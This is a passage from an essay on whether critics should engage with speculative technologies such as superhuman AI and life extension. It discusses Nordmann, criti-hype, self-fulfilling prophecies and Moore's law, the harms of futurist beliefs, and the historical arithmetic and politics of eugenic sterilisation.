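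The charge of credulity is right about people who drop the "if" and treat a possibility as a fact, but others can discuss the possibility without doing so. An engineer who says that a town should have an evacuation plan in case its dam breaks is not predicting that it will break. Whether the plan is worth making depends on how likely the dam is to break and how many people live below it. A philosopher who discussed superhuman AI in the same way, with an honest estimate of the odds, would not be guilty of the sleight of hand that Nordmann describes, though the discussion might still not be worth her time.

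The most influential part of the case is that speculative technologies may distract ethicists from existing ones. Nordmann's example is deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes in a patient's brain relieve tremors or severe depression at the flick of a switch. The technique already existed, and it raises the disturbing possibility of controlling a person's moods from outside. Philosophers had less time to consider it when they were busy with machines that might one day read thoughts.

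*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) describes how the ethics of nanotechnology got ahead of the science. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics was lagging behind, and that only closing the gap could avert a moratorium on nanomaterials. Six years later the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. But according to Nordmann and Rip, ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts and largely overlooking remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

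The editors of one book on nanoethics defended the futuristic topics by arguing that advanced nanotechnology would be so disruptive that even a remote possibility of it deserved consideration. They thought raising an irrelevant concern was less harmful than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores what else the same people could have done with their time. They add that fears about the most extravagant visions can make people suspicious of ordinary, unrelated research.

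The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the idea that attention works like a fixed budget. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they examined whether doomsday warnings about AI make people care less about its present problems. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part in three online experiments, and their concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

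This is good evidence against a common claim about the public. It bears less on Nordmann's claim, because nobody in the experiments had to choose what to do with a research grant. A newspaper reader can worry about two things in hardly more time than it takes to worry about one, but a philosopher who spends three years on a book about immortality cannot spend those years on deep-brain stimulation.

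Defenders of speculative ethics have a better reply: an ethics confined to likely developments would leave scientific research without guidance. Researchers and their funders make their choices while a technology is still unlikely, and those choices help determine what becomes likely. A committee deciding whether to fund research on a new implant has to ask what would happen if the implant worked. If it waits until success is probable, much of the money will have been spent and a company may be preparing to sell the device. Defenders also deny that we can tell much about a question's importance from how speculative it is. Scarce attention should go wherever it does the most good, and sometimes that will be to an unlikely event with very bad consequences.

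Both sides agree that attention is limited but disagree about where to direct it. The reply does not defend a philosopher who studies immortality because it is more fun than hospital software.

The charge of unintelligibility is the weakest of the three. Nordmann says it is strictly impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are. Someone might propose to improve the human species morally, but Nordmann sees no standpoint from which anyone could tell whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. He wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating one another up. He thinks enhancers avoid the problem by treating a person as a collection of functions and asking for more of each, so that smart becomes smarter and long becomes longer.

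It may well be impossible to judge a crowd of Gandhis, but anyone who has watched a parent lose her memory understands what it would mean to keep it, and that is also a change in one function. The charge also works only against promises, since we can understand Joy's fear that robots will clear humanity away like a forest without imagining the inner life of a superior being. And transhumanists can happily accept the charge, since Nordmann himself concedes that some of them may welcome the singularity because it would surprise them utterly, as falling in love does.

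### Criticism as free advertising

Critics may also publicize the advocates' claims. In a 2021 post called *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the seller's claims and so advertises the product. Vice later applied the idea to AI, saying that people who claim a technology could ruin us all are often selling something.

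Suppose a company announces a headband that reads schoolchildren's emotions, and a professor replies that the headband will destroy privacy in the classroom. The company and the professor disagree about whether to buy it, but both say it works. An investor who reads both statements hears that the product is powerful even from someone who appears to oppose it.

Real cases come close to this example. In *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post shared by NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, the education researcher Neil Selwyn admits that it is tempting to attack emotion-detecting AI and brain-wave bands in classrooms without checking whether schools use them, and hardly any do. He thinks that many educational technology firms develop the idea of a product to attract investment and have little interest in building it, and that a critic who takes the idea seriously therefore helps to keep it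 going.

Selwyn discusses a later essay, from 2024, in which Vinsel complains that scholars who say they care about suffering keep writing about "barely existing" technologies. They have an incentive to, because fashionable topics bring citations, book contracts and grants. Vinsel advises critics to start with people in difficulty and then ask what technology has to do with it. He praises Julia Ticona, who recruited insecurely employed workers for her research in places such as phone shops and petrol stations and learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives. She found that being connected could also harm them, because the system they were joining was designed to profit from inequality.

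The newest version of the publicity argument covers AI as a whole. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) compare the alarm about AI with what sociologists call a moral panic, an outburst of public fear out of proportion to the harm. Usually, newspapers and politicians exaggerate a minor incident and blame a marginal group, but the people raising the alarm about AI include the heads of the companies that make it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that these executives vouch for their product's power by calling it a threat to civilisation. They also argue that protesters who attack "AI" as if it were a single technology reinforce the idea that it is an autonomous agent and distract attention from the companies responsible. Lanier made a similar point in 2014 about people who fear the machines.

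The argument assumes that critical attention raises the standing of the thing criticised, but there is little evidence for this. The closest work is probably *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, by the sociologist Adam Hedgecoe (2010). Hedgecoe observes that scholars had studied how hopes and fears about genomic technologies shape those technologies and their regulation, but had paid little attention to the part played by bioethics. He drew on a review of publications to examine it. Such a review can show ethicists repeating a promise, but it is much harder to tell from it whether anybody believed the promise more firmly as a result.

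Nordmann and Rip say that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology are the first to call for ethical debate. Presumably the promoters think the debate helps them, but they may be wrong, or they may want it for other reasons, such as heading off a moratorium.

A proper test would compare movements that critics attacked with similar movements that critics left alone, but this would be difficult because critics tend to choose movements that are already doing well. Nordmann's account of cryonics suggests that respectability can come from something other than critics' attention. He says that when freezing the dead was the main route to immortality, what little public debate there was consisted of wishing the customers well. Immortality became a respectable subject when its advocates could appeal to nanotechnology, which already had an air of scientific authority. The critics he complains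 about arrived after that.

Luccioni and LaCroix also supply some evidence on the other side. They report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, among others, have temporarily halted the construction of data centres in the face of public opposition and pressure on land and electricity. These protests seem to have hindered the companies rather than advertised their products. The disputes were about things people could observe, which fits Vinsel's advice rather well but leaves open whether predictions of doom help the companies.

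Selwyn doubts that scathing articles about exam-monitoring software and emotion detection kept these products from spreading, and he is probably right. But if critics have so little influence, it is hard to blame them when a product succeeds.

### Too many improbable claims

The simplest argument for ignoring the advocates is that their claims are improbable and experts have limited time. Someone can announce in a minute that people will soon live for ever, but a biologist may need a month to explain why they won't. New claims keep appearing, and an expert who felt obliged to answer every extraordinary one would have no time left for her own work.

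The laws of physics forbid very little. Nordmann complains that advocates show only that a technology is physically possible and then talk as though people could build it. In *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones quotes Nordmann as saying that he is "overtaxed" as a citizen if he must prepare for everything that physics allows.

Nordmann criticizes Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that it seemed at least as unwarranted to assume that AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. Bostrom concluded that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that "could well" be false. Nordmann reads this as saying that we must take a thing seriously whenever we can't be sure it is impossible, and compares it to the demand that schools teach creationism because biologists lack absolute proof of evolution. This is a little unfair, because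 "could well" is a claim about likelihood, not just possibility. But Bostrom gives no evidence for that likelihood in the passage, and Nordmann is entitled to ask for some. Machine intelligence also looks the least far-fetched of Nordmann's examples today, which is a reason not to treat a judgment of improbability as permanent.

Somebody also has to make that judgment. A biologist can sensibly ignore a claim if her colleagues have examined it and found it hopeless. But if they are ignoring it because they assume she has examined it, nobody knows whether it is hopeless. Under the argument from improbability, most experts can ignore a claim as long as a few examine it.

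Nordmann agrees. Jones reprints his recommendations, which include a committee of historians and statisticians to assess Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth, and an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. These requests are surprising because Nordmann wants incredible futures to get less attention. He is asking scientists to examine whether such futures are plausible so that ethicists can stop arguing about their consequences. Weizenbaum called debates about feasibility a losing game, and would presumably have declined to take part in either inquiry.

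### Why a "reality check" is harder than it sounds

Nordmann and Rip call for such examinations, which they term "reality checks". Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agree that ethicists should not take promises on trust, but argue that checking them is more complicated. Nobody can compare a statement about the future with reality until the future arrives. Scientists also have strategic reasons to sound confident in public, so asking them is not enough.

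Their example is a modest technology, a chip that researchers in the Netherlands were developing to let men test their fertility at home by counting sperm cells as they passed between electrodes. The announcement promised that the chip would count reliably, that men and their doctors would use it in a certain way, and that this would be a good thing. Each promise needs a different check. Lucivero and colleagues recommend visiting the laboratory to find out about the counting, because researchers are franker about their difficulties there than in press releases. Finding out about the use requires asking patients, gynaecologists and nurses, for example, how a man would obtain the chip and how often he would have to repeat the test.

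It is even harder to judge whether the chip would be a good thing. The announcement praised the privacy of testing at home, but the man would learn only that the test had worked, and would get the result from his gynaecologist. Some patients might prefer not to involve a gynaecologist. Lucivero and colleagues think people usually speculate too little about such questions, because they assume that a new technology will not change anyone's values. The contraceptive pill, for example, separated sex from procreation, which weakened one of the main grounds for condemning homosexuality.

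If a home fertility test takes this much work to evaluate, a promise of superhuman AI takes more, and it is poorly suited to a quick verdict either way. People need to do that work before they can tell everyone else whether to worry, and until then they can only report an impression.

### Watching the believers

Nearly everything in Nordmann's case concerns debate about an imagined future. He does not object to studying what people who believe in that future are doing now. He lists problems that exist before any new technology does: whether researchers are honest about what they can achieve, who makes and who accepts the promises, how funders divide the money, and what visions their calls for proposals promote. He even has a way of studying radical life extension without deciding whether it will work. If biologists already base research on the view that a cell is a factory whose broken machinery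 they can repair, a critic can ask how that view affects our idea of ourselves. This question is close to Weizenbaum's worry about the image of man, and Nordmann says he fully agrees with approaching the subject this way.

Nordmann also does not object to thought experiments. A philosopher can learn something about what people value by asking whether they would choose their present bodies if they could have any other, as long as she does not mistake the question for a forecast. Armin Grunwald, whom Lucivero and colleagues cite, thinks that Nordmann and Rip confuse such exploratory philosophy with applied ethics, but Nordmann distinguishes the two, at least in the 2007 paper.

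So the arguments count against holding a conference on fair access to immortality, writing a criminal code for robots that nobody can build, or criticizing a headband while accepting the manufacturer's description of it. They allow most experts to ignore most extraordinary claims. They do not count against a physicist who checks whether a device could work, or a journalist who asks what a cryonics company has told its customers. Nor do they exempt a laboratory that raises money by promising superhuman AI from scrutiny. By Nordmann's test, a vision deserves scrutiny if it supports research that somebody is currently funding, and the laboratory's vision does this even if the machine never works.

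## How does a belief about technology turn into harm?

Nordmann was happy for critics to study what believers in a speculative technology are doing now. To find harm there, a critic has to explain how a belief about machines that don't exist can hurt anybody. The American sociologist W. I. Thomas began to explain this in 1928: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People act on what they believe, so a false belief can move them as effectively as a true one. For example, a diabetic who believes that an inert herb is a cure may stop taking insulin and die.

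In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) called Thomas's sentence a theorem and illustrated it with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is sound, but one Wednesday a queue forms of men who don't usually get their wages until Saturday. They have heard that the bank is insolvent and want their money. Other depositors see the queue and join it. Since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, the rumour soon comes true.

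Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. Afterwards the prophet can cite events as proof that he was right from the start. Merton also mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in ways that make the prediction fail. Yudkowsky hopes his warnings about superhuman AI will be this kind of prophecy.

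Merton did not expect education to cure such errors. In the 1920s an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations, and in the years around the crash the average rose to 2,276. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, it fell to 28. Insurance doesn't account for the whole drop, but depositors no longer had a reason to panic, even though they understood banks no better than before. Someone who wants to prevent the harm caused by pursuing a technology may likewise be able to do so without changing the believers' minds.

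However, believing in a machine is not enough to make it exist. Merton contrasted a bank, whose solvency depends partly on what its depositors think, with Halley's comet, which keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers predict. Technology falls somewhere between the two. Confidence attracts the money and engineers that any difficult machine needs, but it cannot make a perpetual motion machine work, and people who invest in one will still lose their savings.

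### A forecast that guided an industry

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a physical chemist who co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and later Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, chips with 30 billion transistors still matched the revised forecast in 2017.

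Moore thought the forecast had helped to make itself true. He told Scientific American that companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He joked that the law was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese semiconductor industry, because once Japanese firms had seen memory chips go from one megabit to four and then sixteen, they could multiply by four and know where the industry was going.

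*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes a more deliberate effort. Intel relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so it could not keep to the schedule alone. Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry for this reason and helped turn it into national and international roadmaps.

A company that makes equipment for printing circuits will spend years developing a finer machine only if it expects chip makers to want one, and chip makers will design smaller circuits only if they expect the machine to be ready. If a roadmap sets a date that both sides believe, both can start work, and if both keep to it, they will trust the next date more.

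It is harder to say how much the forecast added. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, asks whether Moore set the improvement in motion or whether it would have happened anyway, since competing firms had good reasons to make better chips without a curve to follow. Mollick (2006) notes that people regard Moore's law as the premier example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but finds that its actual performance doesn't justify such praise. The law also fits Merton's idea imperfectly, because Moore was making an informed guess about something he could influence, not spreading a false rumour. The forecast also depended on what silicon happened to allow, and a roadmap based on a doubling every week would have ruined anyone who followed it.

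Other people have drawn much larger conclusions from Moore's law. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Dale Carrico (2013) complains that futurists treat it as a "destiny engine", inferring from the number of transistors on a chip that human-level AI must arrive and superhuman AI soon after, whatever mistakes AI's champions have made about intelligence. Carrico, who teaches rhetoric, says that one might as well expect superintelligence from a growing pile of abacuses. Faster chips have since advanced machine intelligence considerably, which more abacuses would not have done. But Moore's law was a chipmakers' timetable for chips, and it didn't show when human-level AI would arrive.

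### Promises that turn into budgets

Moore's industry already had products to sell, but sociologists have also studied the effects of expectations when there is no product yet. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements. One of his cases is the worldwide race for high-definition television.

A promise about a technology can become an obligation before anyone has built the technology. Suppose a laboratory tells a ministry that it could build a much sharper television within ten years. Nobody has to do anything yet. Then the ministry pays for a programme, and the laboratory has a target to meet. A second country hears about the programme and starts its own to avoid falling behind, which the first ministry takes as a sign that it chose well. An engineer who doubts that the television will work must now explain why her country should drop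 out of a race.

Other researchers took up the study of expectations in science and technology. *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) was a background paper for a workshop on the subject. By 2006 the subject was established enough that Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced it in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

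Expectations matter most early in a technology's development. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that investors have to keep funding a technology before it has shown any practical value, when only its promise can persuade them. *Biomass boom or bubble?* finds the same with advanced biomass gasification, a way of getting energy from plant matter, and follows the expectations until they disappeared.

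Every new technology performs badly at first, and nobody would have paid to improve the useful ones if nobody had believed in them, so making promises about a technology is not wrong in itself. The sociology explains how a belief attracts funding, but to show that the funding did harm, a critic also has to say what it led to.

### From expectation to damage

The most obvious harm is waste. A funder pays for a false promise while a better project goes without, or a gifted engineer spends ten years on something that was never going to work. The physicist Richard Jones worries about this in a passage quoted in *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones* (Prisco, 2016). Jones says mind uploading is outside the scientific mainstream but could still distort scientific priorities. He expects computational neuroscience to produce fascinating results, but questions whether it deserves so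 much money compared with experiments on the causes of neurodegenerative disease.

Giulio Prisco, president of the Italian Transhumanist Association, replies that "influence" would be a better word than "distort". He says any opinion affects scientific priorities, and that it is democratic for citizens, including transhumanists, to try to influence public policy. He doesn't want speculative research to crowd out urgent work, but he compares it to sending out scouts, who cost little and come back with useful findings.

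Prisco is right that calling a research budget distorted requires some idea of what an undistorted one would look like. Patients' groups also lobby for research, and few people call that distortion. But people who have a right to lobby can still make false forecasts. Prisco thinks mind uploading is very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now alive, so by his own view, a ministry that paid for brain simulation in the hope of uploading today's voters would be making a mistake.

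To prove that a belief wasted money, we need evidence that the funder acted on it and some idea of what the funder would otherwise have done. We often don't know the second, especially when the money is private. A billionaire who loses faith in cryonics may spend the money on a yacht rather than donate it to a hospital. Wasted talent is a little easier to prove, because engineers can usually remember which jobs they turned down.

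A false expectation can also distort public decisions even when nobody spends money on the technology. Officials who expect a breakthrough soon may put off a less exciting solution that already works. Jones fears that geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, could have this effect if people come to see it as relieving them of any obligation to develop sustainable energy. He also thinks that rapid progress in computing has made people wrongly confident that healthcare and energy are advancing just as fast. A government that believes this has less reason to support progress in those fields.

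Evidence of this kind of harm would include budgets, minutes or speeches in which officials gave the expected technology as their reason for waiting. But these records might not be enough to show that the belief caused the delay, because a minister who never wanted to pay for home insulation may use a future technology as an excuse for a decision he would have made anyway.

Belief in a coming transformation can also give people authority they have not earned. If legislators think that an enormous change is near and that only a few people understand it, they will naturally ask those people what to do. Their questions may include who should own the machines, who should bear the losses and which rules should be set aside. Programmers may know a great deal about the machines, but they have no special expertise in these questions, and they may have more to gain from the answers. Carrico makes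 this point with C. S. Lewis's remark that what people call man's power over nature is really a power that some men have, and may or may not let others profit from.

The evidence would be cases in which officials deferred to advocates on questions outside the advocates' field, or excused them from a rule that everyone else had to follow. Cases in which officials merely consulted them would not be enough. Moore had earned a hearing on when smaller transistors would arrive, but that did not entitle him to a say in how to divide the profits.

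The last kind of harm comes from calculations about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or its prospects. In an essay for Boston Review, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil quotes one from the website of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The calculation takes a tiny cut in existential risk, one percentage point divided by a billion and then by a billion again, and values it at 10²⁰ human lives, or a hundred billion billion.

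For a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in the risk to be worth 10²⁰ lives, the future at stake must be worth about 10⁴⁰ lives, whereas fewer than 10¹⁰ people are alive today. Anyone who accepts such a number can justify almost any harm to living people, provided that it reduces the risk. But nobody can measure so small a change in probability, or tell whether a given action has raised or lowered the risk.

A person who reasons like this need not think less of human beings, as Weizenbaum feared believers in the "meat machine" would. She may value everyone now alive and still conclude that future people vastly outnumber them. Caring about people who don't exist yet isn't sinister either, since a town that raises taxes to build a sea wall for its grandchildren does the same. The calculation becomes harmful when someone neglects or sacrifices living people because of it. To show this has happened, a critic must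 identify a particular decision, the people it harmed, and evidence that counting future lives changed the decision. O'Neil doesn't offer such a case. She credits effective altruists, the movement of donors she is criticising, with enormous contributions to international charity.

### Why bother with people this silly?

Carrico calls transhumanists "Robot Cultists" and has written about them for years. Prisco, who says Carrico has insulted him too, reports that Carrico used to be a transhumanist.

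P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* reprints Carrico's explanation of why he criticizes transhumanists. He thinks they have a disproportionate influence on how people discuss technology. He says they play on the panic and greed that rapid change already arouses, turn complicated developments into tales of apocalypse or immortality, and help people in power present themselves as the only ones who understand what is coming. He argues that we shouldn't ignore them just because they are silly, since most of the reactionary movements that have menaced the modern world began as "marginal subcultures of cocksure white boys" who were certain that they held the keys to history.

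His other reason is that transhumanists display ordinary habits of thought in an unusually pure form. Carrico described several of these habits in a 2013 article. People talk about "technology" as a single thing that advances, although some technologies are speeding up while others stall or vanish. They praise progress without saying what it is towards. They speak of enhancement without asking who benefits and what is lost. Drilling a pupil for an examination may enhance her marks while weakening her critical sense, and cosmetic surgery may make a face more fashionable but less distinctive. A management consultant who announces that technology will transform schools leaves out most of what a parent would want to know, and someone who expects technology to abolish death makes the same omissions on a larger scale.

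Jones came round to much of this view after first criticising the technical basis of molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading. In *Does transhumanism matter?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he admits that this criticism hasn't achieved much. Even scientifically trained readers who shared some of his doubts tended to think transhumanism was mostly harmless, and perhaps useful as publicity for science. So he turned to Carrico, who is less interested in how implausible transhumanist ideas are than in how closely they resemble what respectable people already say.

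Jones suggests that one could call transhumanism the state religion of Californian "techno-neoliberalism", and says that every state religion exists to justify the power of those who already have it. A person can make a good living by telling the rich that they deserve to be rich and may live for ever, and the approval of the rich makes the message more respectable. But Jones is more cheerful about progress than Carrico. He has no doubt that his life is better than that of his grandmother, who grew up in rural Wales without electricity, but he doesn't think such improvements are inevitable.

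When a reader objected that Kurzweil has little in common with more careful thinkers such as Bostrom, Jones answered that the movement happily accepted the publicity Kurzweil brought and that he couldn't remember many prominent transhumanists repudiating him. This is a reasonable complaint about the movement's conduct, but it doesn't justify holding Bostrom responsible for the dates Kurzweil predicted.

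In his review, Prisco calls Jones's chapter on the subject "Carrico minus insults" and disputes its picture of transhumanists as believers in destiny. He says that when he and like-minded transhumanists say something will happen, they mean that they plan to do it and are confident they can. He grants that powerful people will exploit any technology they can, but says that others are using technology to give power back to ordinary people, and that transhumanism could as well be the state religion of these others. Jones offers no count of who the believers are or whom they have helped, so his phrase about a state religion remains a suggestion. But even if a forecast is a plan, its proponents still have to show that it is feasible.

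### How much the argument from origins proves

Carrico's remark about marginal subcultures is a good reply to anyone who thinks a silly movement must be harmless, but it doesn't show that a silly movement is likely to do harm. Suppose ten terrible movements arose in a century, and nine of them began as small groups of overconfident young men. If there were nine thousand such groups, only one in a thousand became terrible. The others argued among themselves, ran out of money and disbanded. Beginning small also does little to distinguish bad movements from good ones, since the campaign against slavery began with a few people whose neighbours thought they were peculiar.

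A critic therefore needs some feature that distinguishes the few dangerous movements from the many harmless ones. Jones mentions a plausible one when he says that transhumanism differs from most fringe movements in the wealth, prominence and technical credibility of its Silicon Valley sympathisers. JSTOR Daily's *The First Futurists and the World They Built* makes a similar observation about earlier futurists, some of whom had access to the means to bring their visions about. Wealthy supporters do not make a movement harmful, but they are a reason to find out what they have funded.

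Carrico's claim that the extreme case illuminates the mainstream may also weaken his claim that transhumanists have a disproportionate influence on public debate. If bankers and ministers already talk about technology in this way, transhumanists may be a symptom of the habit and have little to do with causing it. The habit would then survive even if every transhumanist recanted. Carrico can still study them as an unusually clear example of it, but a resemblance between two groups cannot establish that one has influenced the other. To show influence, he would need to trace an idea from the movement to somebody's decision.

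### Know thy futurist

O'Neil, who writes the blog mathbabe, went further than Carrico or Jones in examining who believes what. In her October 2017 essay *Know Thy Futurist*, she argues that people should take futurists seriously, however funny their predictions, because the movement has money, influence, political power and access to the algorithms that increasingly control people's lives. She sorts futurists by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they are worried about the future. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky's followers both believe in a singularity, but only Yudkowsky's followers are worried. A third group, made up of paid speakers and corporate futurists, promotes technology without mentioning a singularity. O'Neil belongs to the fourth, which is worried about existing software, such as programs that reject job applicants or lead judges to pass longer sentences.

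She describes the cheerful believers as mostly rich white men who have never been oppressed and who assume that a system that suits them must be a good one. She says her own group is mostly women, gay men and people of colour, and has little money or influence.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to O'Neil in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He mainly objects that she says a great deal about the futurists' sex, race and class but never argues about whether a singularity will happen. He also accuses her of misunderstanding what a singularity is, and is appalled that she lists a better quality of life through medical breakthroughs among rich men's enthusiasms, since people who aren't privileged also care about being ill.

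Alexander is right that explaining why people hold a belief does not show it to be false. If the seller of a house pays the surveyor, the buyer should give little weight to the surveyor's praise of the roof, but the roof may still be sound, and someone has to inspect it to find out. Similarly, O'Neil's description gives readers a reason not to trust rich men's enthusiasm for the singularity, but no reason to think the enthusiasts are wrong. Alexander makes the same mistake when he suggests that O'Neil cares about futurism only to send the right class signals. Even if that were true, her complaints about sentencing software could still be correct.

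Her interest in who the believers are is more useful for understanding the harm done by pursuing a technology. A belief can do more damage when the people who hold it own companies, and if those owners have never been harmed by an automated decision, they may be slow to notice when one goes wrong. But she doesn't connect the owners' hopes for the future with the design of any particular program, and Lanier's argument about credit ratings has the same gap.

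Alexander also denies that the groups are enemies. He says the organisers of the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI were mainly interested in the distant future but invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and gave the subject plenty of time. The participants signed principles that called for work on both kinds of problem.

O'Neil ends by claiming that, for the average person, a singularity would be no different from a world in which computers already sort them among the losers. Alexander replies that a bad singularity would be different because it would kill them. O'Neil's claim makes sense only if no singularity is coming, and she gives no argument for that.

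## What do eugenics and molecular nanotechnology show?

Carrico, Jones and O'Neil had trouble naming a decision that believers in a coming technology had changed. Such decisions are easy to name in the case of eugenics, because legislatures wrote eugenic beliefs into law.

Eugenicists wanted to improve the inherited quality of a population by influencing who had children. Francis Galton, the English scientist who named the project in 1883, thought people could do "providently, quickly, and kindly" what nature did slowly (quoted in Nautilus' *The Return of a Discredited Pseudoscience*). By the early twentieth century, his followers in Britain and the United States hoped above all to breed out "feeble-mindedness". Officials applied this label both to people with severe disabilities and to poor people who had merely done badly at school or had a child outside marriage.

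Eugenicists expected results soon. The historian Diane Paul, in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, quotes a 1912 forecast by Charles Davenport, then America's leading geneticist. He wrote that if society kept mental defectives and antisocial people apart during their reproductive years, a single generation would reduce "the crop of defectives" to practically nothing. Even if he was right about how the trait was inherited, the reduction would have taken several thousand years longer than he predicted.

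### The arithmetic of sterilisation

Almost all geneticists of the time thought feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait controlled by one gene. People inherit one copy of a gene from each parent, and a recessive trait appears only if both copies are faulty. Carriers, who have one faulty copy, are healthy but pass it to half of their children on average.

Let q be the proportion of all copies in the population that are faulty. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, q² of them will have it and 2q(1 − q) will be carriers. Now suppose that no affected person ever has children. The remaining parents make up 1 − q² of the population, and their faulty copies, which all belong to carriers, come to q(1 − q). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the next generation's proportion, q/(1 + q). After n generations, starting from q₀, the proportion is:

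qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n·q₀)

The formula is easier to use in terms of 1/q, which goes up by exactly one in each generation. If 1 baby in 10,000 has the trait, q₀ is 0.01 and 1/q is 100. To halve the frequency of the gene, 1/q has to reach 200, which takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. At that point, 1 baby in 40,000 will still have the trait.

It takes so long because almost all the faulty copies are in healthy people. At 1 affected birth in 10,000 there are 198 carriers for each affected person, and nobody at the time could tell who they were. The more common the trait is, the faster sterilisation works, as these figures for affected births show:

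| Generations without affected parents | Starting from 1 in 100 | Starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 121 | 1 in 10,201 |
| 3 | 1 in 169 | 1 in 10,609 |
| 22 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 14,884 |
| 100 | 1 in 12,100 | 1 in 40,000 |

The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Aylward and McGuire (2025), in *Defective data*, a history of the British campaign for sterilisation, report that he started from 1 affected person in 100. Reducing this to 1 in 1,000 would take 22 generations, reaching 1 in 10,000 another 68, and reaching 1 in 100,000 another 216. Punnett concluded that nobody could expect real progress for about 8,000 years. He was a eugenicist, but opponents of sterilisation soon used his figures in their pamphlets.

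In 1924 the statistician Ronald Fisher replied in *The Eugenics Review* that Punnett's assumptions were too pessimistic, because affected people often had children with each other, which would make sterilisation work faster. Punnett had asked how long each tenfold reduction would take. Fisher showed that, even under Punnett's assumptions, the policy would prevent 17.4 per cent of cases in the first generation and more than 40 per cent after three generations.

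Both men's arithmetic was correct. Punnett's answer would give no hope to a government that wanted to abolish feeble-mindedness, but Fisher's might please one that wanted fewer people in institutions. Fisher's figure, however, depends heavily on the trait being common. If only 1 person in 10,000 had it, the same policy would prevent about 2 per cent of cases in the first generation.

Fisher's figure of 17.4 per cent also depends on feeble-mindedness being a simple recessive trait, and doctors who worked with the patients had reason to doubt that. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, who called the figure an absurdity, estimated that only about 5 per cent of people certified as mentally deficient had parents who were certified too. Fisher's assumptions imply that about 19 per cent of affected people should have had at least one affected parent. The gap is large, though the two percentages are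 not strictly comparable because certification missed many people.

Feeble-mindedness was not one condition, let alone a simple recessive one. In the 1930s, for example, a woman approached the researcher Julia Bell because she feared that her son was developing a disability she had seen in her sisters' sons. With the woman's help, Bell and a colleague traced what doctors now call fragile X syndrome, which follows a different pattern of inheritance. Undark's *An Unflinching Critique of the Eugenics Movement* (2022) reports the geneticist Adam Rutherford's explanation that hundreds of genes affect intelligence, and that only about half of its variation within a population is thought to be genetic. Selection on such a trait follows different arithmetic and isn't always slow. Farmers get quick results with some traits of this kind, but they decide which animals mate and how the animals live.

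### The geneticists who knew

In a popular version of this history, science defeated eugenics. According to Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics*, the Hardy–Weinberg equation, which geneticists use to estimate the number of carriers, showed that sterilising affected people would never appreciably reduce the proportion of mental defectives.

Paul rejects this version. In their paper *Did Eugenics Rest on an Elementary Mistake?*, she and Hamish Spencer answer that it did not. The historian Robert Proctor, praising Paul's *The Politics of Heredity*, says that many eugenicists were up to date on their science and that political events did far more to discredit the movement.

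The dates support Paul. Godfrey Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg published their work in 1908, geneticists had drawn the consequences for eugenics by 1917, and the error in promises like Davenport's was well understood by the early 1920s. But Paul says this knowledge seems not to have led anyone committed to eugenics to give it up. She gives no count, and she admits that she looked mainly at geneticists, so doctors or social workers may have reacted differently. The publisher's description of one of her books says that most geneticists remained enthusiastic about eugenics through at least the 1930s.

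The American geneticist Herbert Jennings did much to explain to the public how slowly sterilisation would remove faulty genes. He still wrote in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain", even if sterilisation removed only a small proportion of those genes.

Jennings's position is consistent. If sterilising somebody does no harm, preventing one case in fifty is worthwhile, and so is preventing one in a thousand. Fisher seems to have thought that it did very little harm. According to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, an article that critics have attacked as a defence of him, he considered the operation less mutilating than "drawing a tooth" and insisted that patients should consent to it. Correcting the two men's calculations could show only that the benefit was small, so a critic who wanted to change their minds would have had to persuade them that the operation seriously harmed the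 patient.

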